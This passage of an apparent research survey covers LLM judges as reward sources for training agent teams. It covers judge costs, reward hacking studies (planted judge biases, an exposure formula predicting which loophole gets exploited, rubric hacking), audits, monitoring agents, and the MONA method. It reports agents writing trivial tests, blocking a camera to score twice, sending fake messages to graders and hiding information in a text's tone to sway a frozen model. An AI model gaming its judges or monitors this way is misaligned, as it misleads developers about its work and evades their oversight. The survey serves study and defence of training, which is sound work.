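The dollar estimate fits this higher count better. It implies about a quarter of a cent per call, which is plausible at the listed prices of $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens. With only 3,000 to 10,000 calls, each would cost about 1.5 cents, enough to pay for 200,000 input tokens.

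At two to five seconds each, 20,000 to 61,000 calls would take 11 to 85 hours if made one after another. The run took 8 to 12 hours because the program makes many calls at once. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the run's eight chips would cost $160 to $240. Fees are therefore a moderate part of the total cost for a short task and a cheap judge.

Longer tasks need more judging. In the last ten updates of the fixed-weight video-editing run, attempts averaged about 80 turns, and each update used 128 attempts. With three judgments for every block of ten turns, that is roughly 3,000 calls per update. Judging each turn separately would have taken ten times as many. Gradually reducing the weight of the process scores to zero also saves money, because training then no longer needs them. HindSearch reduces the cost by judging only failures, and this judging adds about 15% to the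 time for each training step.

Checking an answer against a key takes almost no work, but someone has to make the key. Zhao and colleagues generated 2,352 editing tasks and had 925 left after removing or repairing those with faults such as contradictory instructions or leaked answers. Outcome rewards can also take a lot of work when a judge has to rate the final result, as with Fine Cut, where each attempt required seven ratings.

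### Whether providers allow it

Developers who use a commercial model as a judge must also follow its provider's terms. Anthropic's *K12 terms*, which apply to schools, forbid customers to use its services "to train competing AI models" without its approval. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* quotes the same rule from the company's commercial terms. The rule covers use of the service for this purpose, so it seems to apply to scores as well as to text that another model copies. It is less clear whether a small agent that a company trains for its own data analysis counts as a competing model. MAPPA's judge came from Google, so Anthropic's terms didn't apply to it.

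Anthropic has publicly objected to this kind of use. In February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, it accused DeepSeek of extracting capabilities from Claude through more than 150,000 exchanges. Some were rubric-based grading tasks that, according to Anthropic, "made Claude function as a reward model for reinforcement learning". Anthropic used IP addresses, account data and other technical evidence to attribute the activity to DeepSeek. It didn't say how many of the exchanges were grading tasks.

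Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a commentary on the accusation, describes 150,000 exchanges as a small number for training a large language model. The number is substantial for training small agents, because by the calculation above it would cover all the judge calls for two to seven MAPPA runs on mathematics.

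## How agents learn to exploit the judge

A judge's score can rise without the work getting any better. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain how by splitting the score into three parts:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is the amount the judge adds to a score for features that don't improve the work, such as length or self-praise. Noise is random error in the score. By one definition, reward hacking occurs when training increases the average bias while the average true quality stops improving or declines.

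Suppose an agent's work has a true quality of 0.50 early in training, and the judge's bias adds 0.05 to the score. Later, the quality is 0.45 and the bias adds 0.25. The score has risen from 0.55 to 0.70, but the work is worse. Bias causes this harm only when it depends on something the agent can change, because normalization cancels a bonus that every action gets. The strict definition of hacking used here excludes runs in which quality and bias rise together, even if bias supplies most of the gain.

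### Biases that judges already have

Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that language-model judges favor long answers, flattery and answers that vouch for themselves. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) also lists position bias, where a judge favors an answer because of its place in a comparison, and self-preference, where a judge favors text it wrote. MAPPA's judge scores one action at a time, so position bias shouldn't affect it. Self-preference may matter little at first, since Qwen agents don't write like Gemini, but training could reward them for writing more like it.

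Wahi describes an optimizer that exploited a judge's favored wording. An agent reviewed compliance documents, and a judge checked whether its reasons for flagging a clause matched a human reviewer's reasons. The optimizer, a second language model, kept rewriting the agent's instructions to raise the pass rate. It eventually made the agent open every explanation with a standard passage full of the judge's preferred terms. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding faulty clauses.

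This optimizer changed a prompt rather than an agent's weights. An agent trained with reinforcement learning would have to find the wording by trial and error, but its training also reinforces whatever raises the score.

### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody can observe true quality directly, and a judge's biases are hard to tell apart. Wang and colleagues therefore built CHERRL, a training environment that adds one known bias to a judge:

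reward = clean score + 0.5 × b

The clean score comes from an ordinary judge and stands in for true quality. A second judge sets b to 1 if the response contains the planted feature and to 0 if it doesn't. Both judges are Qwen3.5-27B. The model in training is Qwen3-4B, the same base model as in MAPPA, but here it writes single responses and uses no tools.

The researchers tried four features on two kinds of task: following detailed instructions and answering health questions. The features were certain favored words, a warm tone, self-praise and a fixed three-part layout. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were the warm tone when following instructions and the layout when answering health questions, possibly because the model rarely wrote that way on those tasks.

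The table shows how the planted biases affected real ability. HealthBench tests the models trained on health questions, and IFBench tests those trained on instructions.

| Training | HealthBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 31.7 |
| Clean judge | 47.4 | 33.3 |
| Judge that favors certain words | 44.4 | 27.3 |
| Judge that favors a warm tone | 43.2 | – |
| Judge that favors a fixed layout | – | 27.3 |
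| Judge that favors self-praise | 36.1 | 23.7 |

On HealthBench, the model scored 47.4 after training with the clean judge but 36.1 after training with the judge that favored self-praise, well below its score before training. With the other two biases, it made only a small part of the gain it made with the clean judge. The IFBench results are stronger evidence because a program can check whether the model followed the test's instructions, so the scores don't depend on another judge.

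A test that relies on a language model can miss the damage. On Arena-Hard, where a model compares pairs of answers, the instruction-trained model scored 10.5 when trained with the judge biased toward self-praise and 8.5 when trained with the clean judge. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model comparing the answers has some of the planted biases too.

### Why agents find some biases sooner

Wang and colleagues identified the start of hacking as the point where the reward had diverged from the clean score and the planted feature had become common among top-scoring responses. They estimated this point using 12 combinations of thresholds and chose the most frequent result.

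| Task | Favored feature | Training step when hacking began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Warm tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health questions | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Fixed layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio shows whether the feature was more common in good responses than in poor ones during the first 60 training steps, before any hacking began. It is the odds that a good response contains the feature, divided by the odds that a poor one does. A ratio of 0.53 means that if 10% of poor responses contained self-praise, about 5.6% of good ones did.

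Hacking started later where the ratio was lower. A plausible explanation is that the clean part of the reward discourages features that appear mostly in poor responses, which works against the bonus, but doesn't discourage features with a ratio near 1. This explanation rests on six runs with one model, and the ratio doesn't account for how common each feature was to begin with.

Once hacking began, it usually spread fast. The planted feature became at least 40% more common over the next 100 steps in every run except the one with the fixed layout. When asked to produce that layout, Qwen3-4B succeeded in only 66% of trials, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A larger bonus didn't make the layout spread faster.

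### Predicting which flaw an agent will exploit first

Because the researchers chose CHERRL's biases, the experiment can't show which of a judge's own flaws an agent would find. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied this with seven judges that compare an answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one. Most of these judges sometimes accept responses that contain no mathematics, such as meaningless symbols, bare claims to be correct, or text posing as a message to the grader. The researchers sorted such responses into 14 patterns and calculated an exposure for each:

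exposure = responses per training step × share with the pattern × share of those the judge accepts

The result is how many rewards the pattern should receive per training step at the start of training. Each step in these experiments had 256 responses. The table shows two runs with the same judge, each with two main patterns competing.

| Run | Pattern | Share of responses | Accepted by the judge | Exposure |
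|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 |
| A | Unsupported claim of proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 |
| B | Unsupported claim of proof | 1.40% | 90% | 3.2 |
| B | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.4 |

For the claim of authority, the calculation is 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3. In run A, the agent exploited this pattern first, although the judge accepted the other pattern more often. In run B, it first exploited the unsupported claim of proof, although it had produced more fake system messages. The agent began exploiting the judge at step 60 in both runs.

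Agents exploited the judge in 12 of the main experiment's 36 runs. In all 12, the pattern with the highest exposure appeared first. Predictions based only on the judge's acceptance rate would have been right in six of those runs, and predictions based only on the agent's production rate would have been right in two. The researchers then recorded predictions before six further runs, including A and B, and the predictions based on exposure were right in all six.

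Patterns with twice the exposure also took hold in roughly half the time. This fits a simple account in which a pattern takes hold after being rewarded a few hundred times, so the one rewarded fastest takes hold first. But exposure describes only the start of training. In six runs, a second pattern took hold later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first.

### Why hard prompts matter and accuracy predicts little

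The model exploited the judge only on hard problems, which it had solved once or twice in eight tries before training, and never on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times.

The algorithm was GRPO, with groups of eight responses. If a judge accepts a share q of a group, each accepted response has an advantage of

A = √(7(1 − q) / 8q)

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of responses to hard problems, which gives an accepted response an advantage of about 1.9. On easy problems they accepted about 65%, which gives an accepted response an advantage of about 0.7. The same exploit therefore had more than twice the effect on hard problems. On easy problems it also had to compete with correct answers. A pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time becomes less common with training if the judge accepts 65% of responses on average.

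A judge's accuracy barely helped predict exploitation. Lyu and colleagues measured how well different scores separated exploited patterns from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Exposure scored 0.974 and accuracy 0.379. The accuracy figure comes from just four judges, so it doesn't prove that accurate judges are more vulnerable. But in one direct comparison on hard problems, a judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three runs, while a judge with 93.3% accuracy was exploited in one.

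Accuracy tests miss these flaws because they use ordinary answers. Only 19 of the untrained model's 174,760 answers to the candidate problems matched any of the 14 patterns. A typical test of 1,000 such answers would contain no matches, so a judge could get a near-perfect score and still accept most nonsense answers.

### What carries over to frontier judges of single steps

Because the patterns were so rare, Lyu and colleagues had to make them more common before training. In the main experiment, they replaced about a quarter of the examples in a short fine-tuning stage with the patterns, and in the six later runs they replaced 3% to 3.8%. Three control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation within 300 training steps. The formula predicts this result, because even a judge that accepted all 14 patterns would have given only about 0.03 rewards per step.

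Exploits don't always have to be planted. Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment in which 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give empty responses, which the judge accepted.

Most of the judges in the exposure study were also small, and all of them graded final answers. The largest, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, still accepted one meaningless string on 85% of problems. A newer Qwen model with 27 billion parameters accepted each pattern on at most 1.5% of problems.

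Stronger judges make subtler mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked such mistakes without planting any. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, using a judge that marked each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 training steps, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. The table shows the share of these that all three rejected.

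| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but both judges made the same kinds. They passed criteria that the answer only partly met, gave credit for things the answer only implied, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim.

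Using a stronger judge didn't fix a flawed rubric. The three frontier models compared medical answers from the model trained with the stronger judge against the untrained model's. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded an answer for including something, and little of it penalized errors or padding. The trained model wrote longer answers with more false claims. MAPPA's data-science prompt, which mainly has the judge check whether code ran and files exist, could have a similar weakness.

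These experiments all scored finished responses. The clearest case of an agent exploiting scores on single actions is the video-editing agent that kept inspecting footage to get higher scores from its judge. The model that learned to think without solving the problem got its scores from a trained reward model rather than a prompted judge, and MAPPA's drift toward regression tasks may not have been reward hacking.

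The reasoning behind exposure should still apply to single actions, because training can't reinforce a habit that the agent never shows or that the judge never overrates. Suppose a data-science team takes 320 actions per training step, 5% of them falsely claim that a check passed, and the judge overrates half of those, or 320 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 8 actions per step. These numbers are invented, and nobody appears to have measured them for a frontier judge. Such a judge would probably reject obvious nonsense, but small agents may make false claims often enough without anyone planting them.

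Hard problems may have a weaker effect in MAPPA because its batch normalization, unlike GRPO, doesn't give extra weight to a single good score on a hard task. An overrated action would still score higher than honest but unsuccessful work on the same task.

### Audits before training

Developers could estimate the risk of exploitation before training. They would test how often the judge misses each known flaw, sample the agent's work to see how often that flaw appears, and multiply the two rates. Lyu and colleagues needed only 4,000 samples for each kind of problem, about 5% as many responses as a training run. This audit is more informative about the risk than an accuracy test, but it can cover only flaws that developers already know about.

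Fixing the flaw that an agent exploits first may not help for long. Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the first pattern the agent had exploited. The agent exploited another pattern instead, only 10 training steps later than in the original run in one case and 20 in the other. Gupta and Joshi report a better result from retraining a judge on known flaws. This prevented all eight of the collapses seen with the original judge, but a new search still found strings that the retrained judge accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

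An audit should also test the judge on examples that were not used to write its prompt. Wahi's team tuned a judge of code quality on 15 directories of code until its scores matched the reference scores 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 directories, the scores matched 51.9% of the time. Part of the drop could come from errors in the reference scores, because people had scored only 15 of the 54 directories and a model calibrated to their scores had labeled the other 39.

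Rewriting the rubric didn't improve that judge's agreement on the full set, which was 46.3% with the original prompt. Making the judge explain its reasoning before giving a score raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, a net gain of three directories over the original prompt. In MAPPA's printed samples, the score comes before the reasoning.

### Monitoring during training

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the point where hacking starts. It reads prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the clean scores or the planted bias. It compares early responses with late ones, guesses what has changed, measures how common the change is at different points in training, and narrows down when it began.

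The best version of the monitoring agent detected hacking in all six runs where it occurred, and its estimate of when the hacking began was off by 20 training steps on average. Most of that error came from the fixed-layout run, where hacking developed gradually. Each search cost about five cents. A simpler monitor that examined sampled steps separately failed to detect hacking in three of the six runs, even when given the scores, because a closing phrase that looks normal in one response becomes suspicious only when it spreads to others. The agent sometimes misdescribed the exploit it had found. Every test run also contained exactly one planted bias, so the six runs don't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm in clean training or how well it would handle several biases at once.

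Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. They give the model the rubric, have it write responses, and measure how much less likely it is to write the same responses without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the three frontier models' scores peaked. With the weaker judge, the training score kept rising long after that point. The method indicates when to stop training, but it can't detect a bad rubric, because a model can learn to follow a bad rubric too.

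The behavioral measures that Li and colleagues recommend, such as response length, require even fewer resources. A sudden change in one of them is a reason to read the agents' work, but it does not prove hacking.

### Using several judges

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. The panel of nine that was worth about two independent votes comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which tested it on 1,000 items. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula turns this into the number of votes:

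9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.391). All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Requiring a unanimous vote wouldn't catch those errors, and an agent could learn to produce more of the kind of work that causes them.

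Developers can also keep a second judge out of training and use it only to check progress, but an agent can learn to fool a judge that never scored it. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which models trained by judges that reason before scoring also fooled the researchers' stronger reference judge. One of these models won 89.6% of its comparisons on a creative-writing test. Gupta and Joshi also found no tests of combined judges in reinforcement learning, so their value as a defense during training is unknown.

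### Fixed checks

A program can verify some facts that a judge would otherwise take on trust. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes an agent that had to find out whether someone had created a certain page on a company's wiki. The agent reported that no such page existed, but it did. Two frontier models read the question and the answer, but not the log of the agent's tool calls, and scored the answer 0.90 and 0.85. A program that compared the answer with the company's records gave it 0, and the log showed that the agent had never retrieved the page. MAPPA's judge sees tool results only for the action it is scoring, so it could also fail to notice that an agent had skipped a search it should have made earlier.

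*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) combines fixed checks with a judge during training. The judge scores a coding agent on good working habits, such as repeatedly trying to fix a problem and testing the result. An agent could fake this by rerunning the same test, so a program checks each tool call for repetition and for commands that do nothing. It gives −1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, so the agent can't collect points by satisfying the checks. In MAPPA, a penalty like this would also offset some of the incentive to take extra actions.

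Wahi's team let fixed rules overrule a language-model reviewer. Over about 50 rounds of prompt changes, their safeguards stopped or reversed 13 changes. Fixed checks caught seven of them. One of these checks was a planted test case that no agent could pass honestly, which exposed agents that had copied answers from saved files. The other six changes had passed the fixed checks and the reviewer had approved them, and the team caught them only by rerunning the tests. In one case, the pass rate had dropped from 88.9% to 33.3%. Tasks without an answer key may have no such tests to rerun.

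Occasional use of ground truth may not be enough to stop a model from exploiting a flawed judge. Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues also tried switching from the flawed checker to a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect checker on one training step in ten got stalled models improving again. Preventing a collapse required using it on one step in two, and even then the model kept producing the text that triggered the flaw.

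## Exploits that take several steps, and short-sighted training as a remedy

An agent can spread an exploit over several actions, so that no single action looks bad enough to get a low score. Suppose the Modeler on the data-science team uses one turn to set aside some rows for checking its model, but accidentally leaves copies of them in the training data. The judge gives this split 0.6. On the next turn, the Modeler trains a model and reports 99% accuracy on the rows it set aside. The judge reads that figure in the tool output and gives 0.9. In another attempt, the Modeler makes a clean split and gets 0.7. It then reports 61% accuracy, which is a fair measure of the model, but the judge takes it as a sign of a poor method and gives 0.5.

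These scores are invented, but they show how the rule for combining scores decides which split training favors.

| Value of the first action | Leaky split | Clean split |
|---|---|---|
| Its own score plus the later score, as in MAPPA | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| The lowest score in the attempt | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Its own score only | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The judge scored the clean split higher than the leaky one. Return-to-go reverses that order because it credits the leaky split with the inflated result it made possible. Taking the minimum, as Cheng and colleagues do, doesn't help here because it also depends on later scores, which an agent can inflate.

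*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines multi-step reward hacking as an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward, where at least two steps are needed for that total but neither is enough alone. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself. Multi-step hacking can be harder to detect because early actions can corrupt the evidence that a judge uses to score later ones.

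*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested two related models on the same multi-step tasks with tools and found substantially more reward hacking in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning, than in DeepSeek-V3. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding up later rewards.

### How MONA works

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Farquhar and colleagues developed it at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action to maximize its return-to-go. MONA trains the action at step i to maximize only

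immediate rewardᵢ + approvalᵢ

The immediate reward measures what the action achieves at once, and is often 0 until the end of the task. The approval is an estimate by an overseer, either a person or a language model, of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. An agent can therefore still learn long plans, but its foresight comes from the overseer's predictions instead of later rewards.

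A theorem in the paper identifies which incentives MONA removes. An agent has an incentive to control something if its action can affect that thing and, through it, a reward the agent is trained to maximize. In ordinary training, an action affects the next state, which affects all later states and rewards, so the incentive extends to all of them. MONA trains the agent to maximize only the current reward and approval, so the incentive covers only those two and the state that the action directly produces.

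The theorem doesn't cover every possible failure. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. It might also set up an exploit by accident because the set-up earns approval for some other reason, or it might carry over a bad habit from earlier training.

An agent given short-sighted training can do more than copy its overseer. Suppose the approval equals the total reward a human expert would go on to earn after each action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent perfectly trained on this approval earns at least as much as the expert. At every step, it picks the action after which the expert could expect to earn the most, and repeating this can't lower the expected total.

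### Learning to write trivial tests

The clearest experiment used 649 short programming problems. For each problem, an agent built on Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests, then a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the model scored whether each test was valid and correct, but was not instructed to check whether the tests covered the whole problem. The reward for the program was the share of these tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. This setup imitates tasks without an answer key, where developers rely on the agent to help define success.

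Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards, but ordinary training also credited the tests with the program's later reward, which had ten times the weight of the tests' own score.

After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents made fewer obvious mistakes, but their tests had begun to differ. One problem was to write a program that capitalizes the first and last letter of every word. The ordinary agent tested it only on single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested it on sentences.

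By about step 500, the ordinary agent was openly exploiting the set-up. For a sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Sorting took eight more characters, which added 0.016 to the length penalty, so the ordinary agent's useless program earned slightly more reward. The ordinary agent later settled on repeating one test and returning a constant.

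Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned a higher measured reward but did worse on held-out tests that the agent hadn't written.

It is less obvious why the MONA agent wrote good tests, since trivial tests can also be correct. Filan (2025) asked one of the paper's authors about this in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*. Lindner thought the main reason was that the scoring model gave slightly higher scores to thorough tests, even though its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. His team never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone. MONA removed the reward for making tests easy, but the agent probably wrote good tests because the scoring model favored them. If the scoring model rated trivial and thorough tests equally, MONA would give the agent no incentive to write thorough ones.

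### Blocking the camera

A second experiment used a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. A camera ends the attempt when it detects a box going in, so the intended result is one box and one point. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box, then push both boxes into the hole for two points.

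Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from a policy that pushes in only one box. They then varied the horizon, the number of steps of reward that training took into account. The agent learned to block the camera with long horizons but not with the one-step horizon that MONA uses, even though it received the same approval in both cases.

They also repeated the comparison with a neural network that learned by trial and error. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from the published data:

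| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Pushed in one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA works only by keeping the agent from discovering the exploit. They started MONA training with an agent that always blocked the camera, and it unlearned the behavior in about as many training steps as a new agent needed to learn the task.

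The approval in these runs was perfect, but a real overseer's would not be. When the researchers added random noise to it, the one-step agent solved the task less consistently. A longer horizon made up for some of the lost foresight, and even with a lot of noise, they could find a horizon at which the agent performed well without cheating. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it cheated less than with very noisy approval.

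When blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons were still safe. But developers can't use this result to choose a horizon for a real agent, because they don't know how many steps its exploits would need.

Heath replaced the perfect approval with a learned one. The reward was the difference between the outputs of two simple classifiers, one predicting whether an action belonged to intended behavior and the other whether it belonged to cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails has few chances to cheat. The run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The classifiers had also learned from labeled examples of cheating, whereas MONA is meant for overseers who can't recognize the exploit.

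### Approval that depends on results

MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues list six sources, roughly from safest to least safe.

| Source of the approval | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task after this action | Allows only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | Misses good plans that the overseer can't foresee |
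| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the estimate | It may foresee a high reward without reporting that an exploit produces it |
| The overseer finishes the task, and the result counts | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing an exploit |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Nearly the same incentives as ordinary training |
| The agent finishes the real task | Identical to ordinary training |

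The test-writing experiment used the second source. The researchers also tried a source of approval that depends on results. The agent took the first step of a two-step task, a frozen model completed the task, and the frozen model's result served as the approval. The agent learned to hide forbidden information in the tone of its text, and this information swayed the frozen model's decision. Multi-step hacking came back even though training was still short-sighted, because the final result had become part of the first step's reward.

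This finding conflicts with some of the best methods for assigning credit. Replay methods such as Chen and colleagues' C3 reward whichever message leads to the best result, even if that message sets up an exploit. So they are safest when agents can't influence how the result is measured, as with a fixed answer key.

### What MAPPA would have to change

MAPPA scores single actions but optimizes the sum of those scores, so it isn't short-sighted. Lindner told Filan that some people once used "process supervision" to mean training like MONA. The term now usually means rewarding individual steps the way MAPPA does.

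Summing scores over an agent's turns removes MONA's protection within those turns. The Modeler has up to five turns, so it has the most opportunity to take steps that raise a later score. Some protection remains between agents because the sums don't cross from one agent to another, so the Data Engineer gains nothing by inflating the Analyst's score. Li and colleagues' proposal to trace the outcome back through the team would remove this protection, since every agent would then get a share of the credit for the final result. That would be a problem whenever the agents can tamper with how the result is measured.

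Developers could regain the protection within each agent's turns by training every action on its own score. This small code change would also end the incentive to take extra actions. The judge would then have to account for each action's later effects in that action's score. The mathematics prompt already covers how much an output helps the whole team succeed, but the data-science prompt would need to cover how useful each action is likely to be. Otherwise, a Data Engineer that spent its first turn looking at the tables could get a low score, with no later scores to make up for it.

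Tool results are a harder problem. Farquhar and colleagues write that approval shouldn't use direct observations of an action's consequences, but MAPPA's judge reads the output of the code it is scoring. Hiding all tool output would make the judge much less accurate, and MONA doesn't require it, because MONA allows the immediate reward to depend on what an action just did. In the test-writing experiment, that reward came from running the program.

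Output that looks like success is dangerous when the agent produced it itself, as with the Modeler's 99% accuracy. According to Filan, this kind of approval goes wrong when the overseer sees that the result is good but not how the agent got it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the high reward won't encourage the exploit, and one who understands how the exploit works will reject it. Tool output can show a judge the good result without showing how the agent got it.

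One compromise would be to split the score between a program and the judge. The program could check whether the code ran and saved its files, and measure accuracy on rows the agent never had access to. The judge would read only the code and estimate how useful it will be. Nobody appears to have tested this split, or MAPPA without the sum.

Even then, the Modeler could split the data, train the model and report its accuracy in a single script. MONA offers no protection here because the whole exploit would fit in one action. Agents may learn to do this if they control where a step ends. In *ScalePRM* (2025), models trained on one kind of step score put their whole solution into one step to get a perfect score. With another kind, they split simple operations into many steps. Developers of a team like MAPPA's could require separate turns for splitting the data and training the model.

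There is also little evidence on how MONA works with teams. Farquhar and colleagues tried it with two agents that bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to prevent this. The agents tried several ways to coordinate, including hiding their price limits in the size of their opening bids, but settled on honest bidding under both methods, so the experiment couldn't show whether MONA helps.

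### Costs and limits

MONA doesn't stop single-step exploits. In the test-writing experiment, the agent sometimes wrote programs that listed each test's input and returned the expected output, so the researchers penalized long programs. They argue that single-step exploits are usually easier to detect than multi-step ones, if each step is small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. Flattery also fits in a single response, so MONA doesn't prevent it.

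MONA may also reduce performance, because an agent won't learn any strategy that its overseer can't follow, whether harmful or brilliant. The paper's example is move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against Lee Sedol. The move looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be excellent. Lindner expects the loss to be tolerable because people can recognize many good ideas that they wouldn't have had themselves. Filan suggested measuring the loss by training a Go program on the approval of a strong amateur-level program and seeing how far the trained program surpasses that level. Approval is also expensive to collect, especially from people.

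For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They advised better monitoring first, since developers could still find and fix most exploits. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and developers don't trust their monitor to catch them all. Ordinary training against a weak monitor can teach an agent to evade it.
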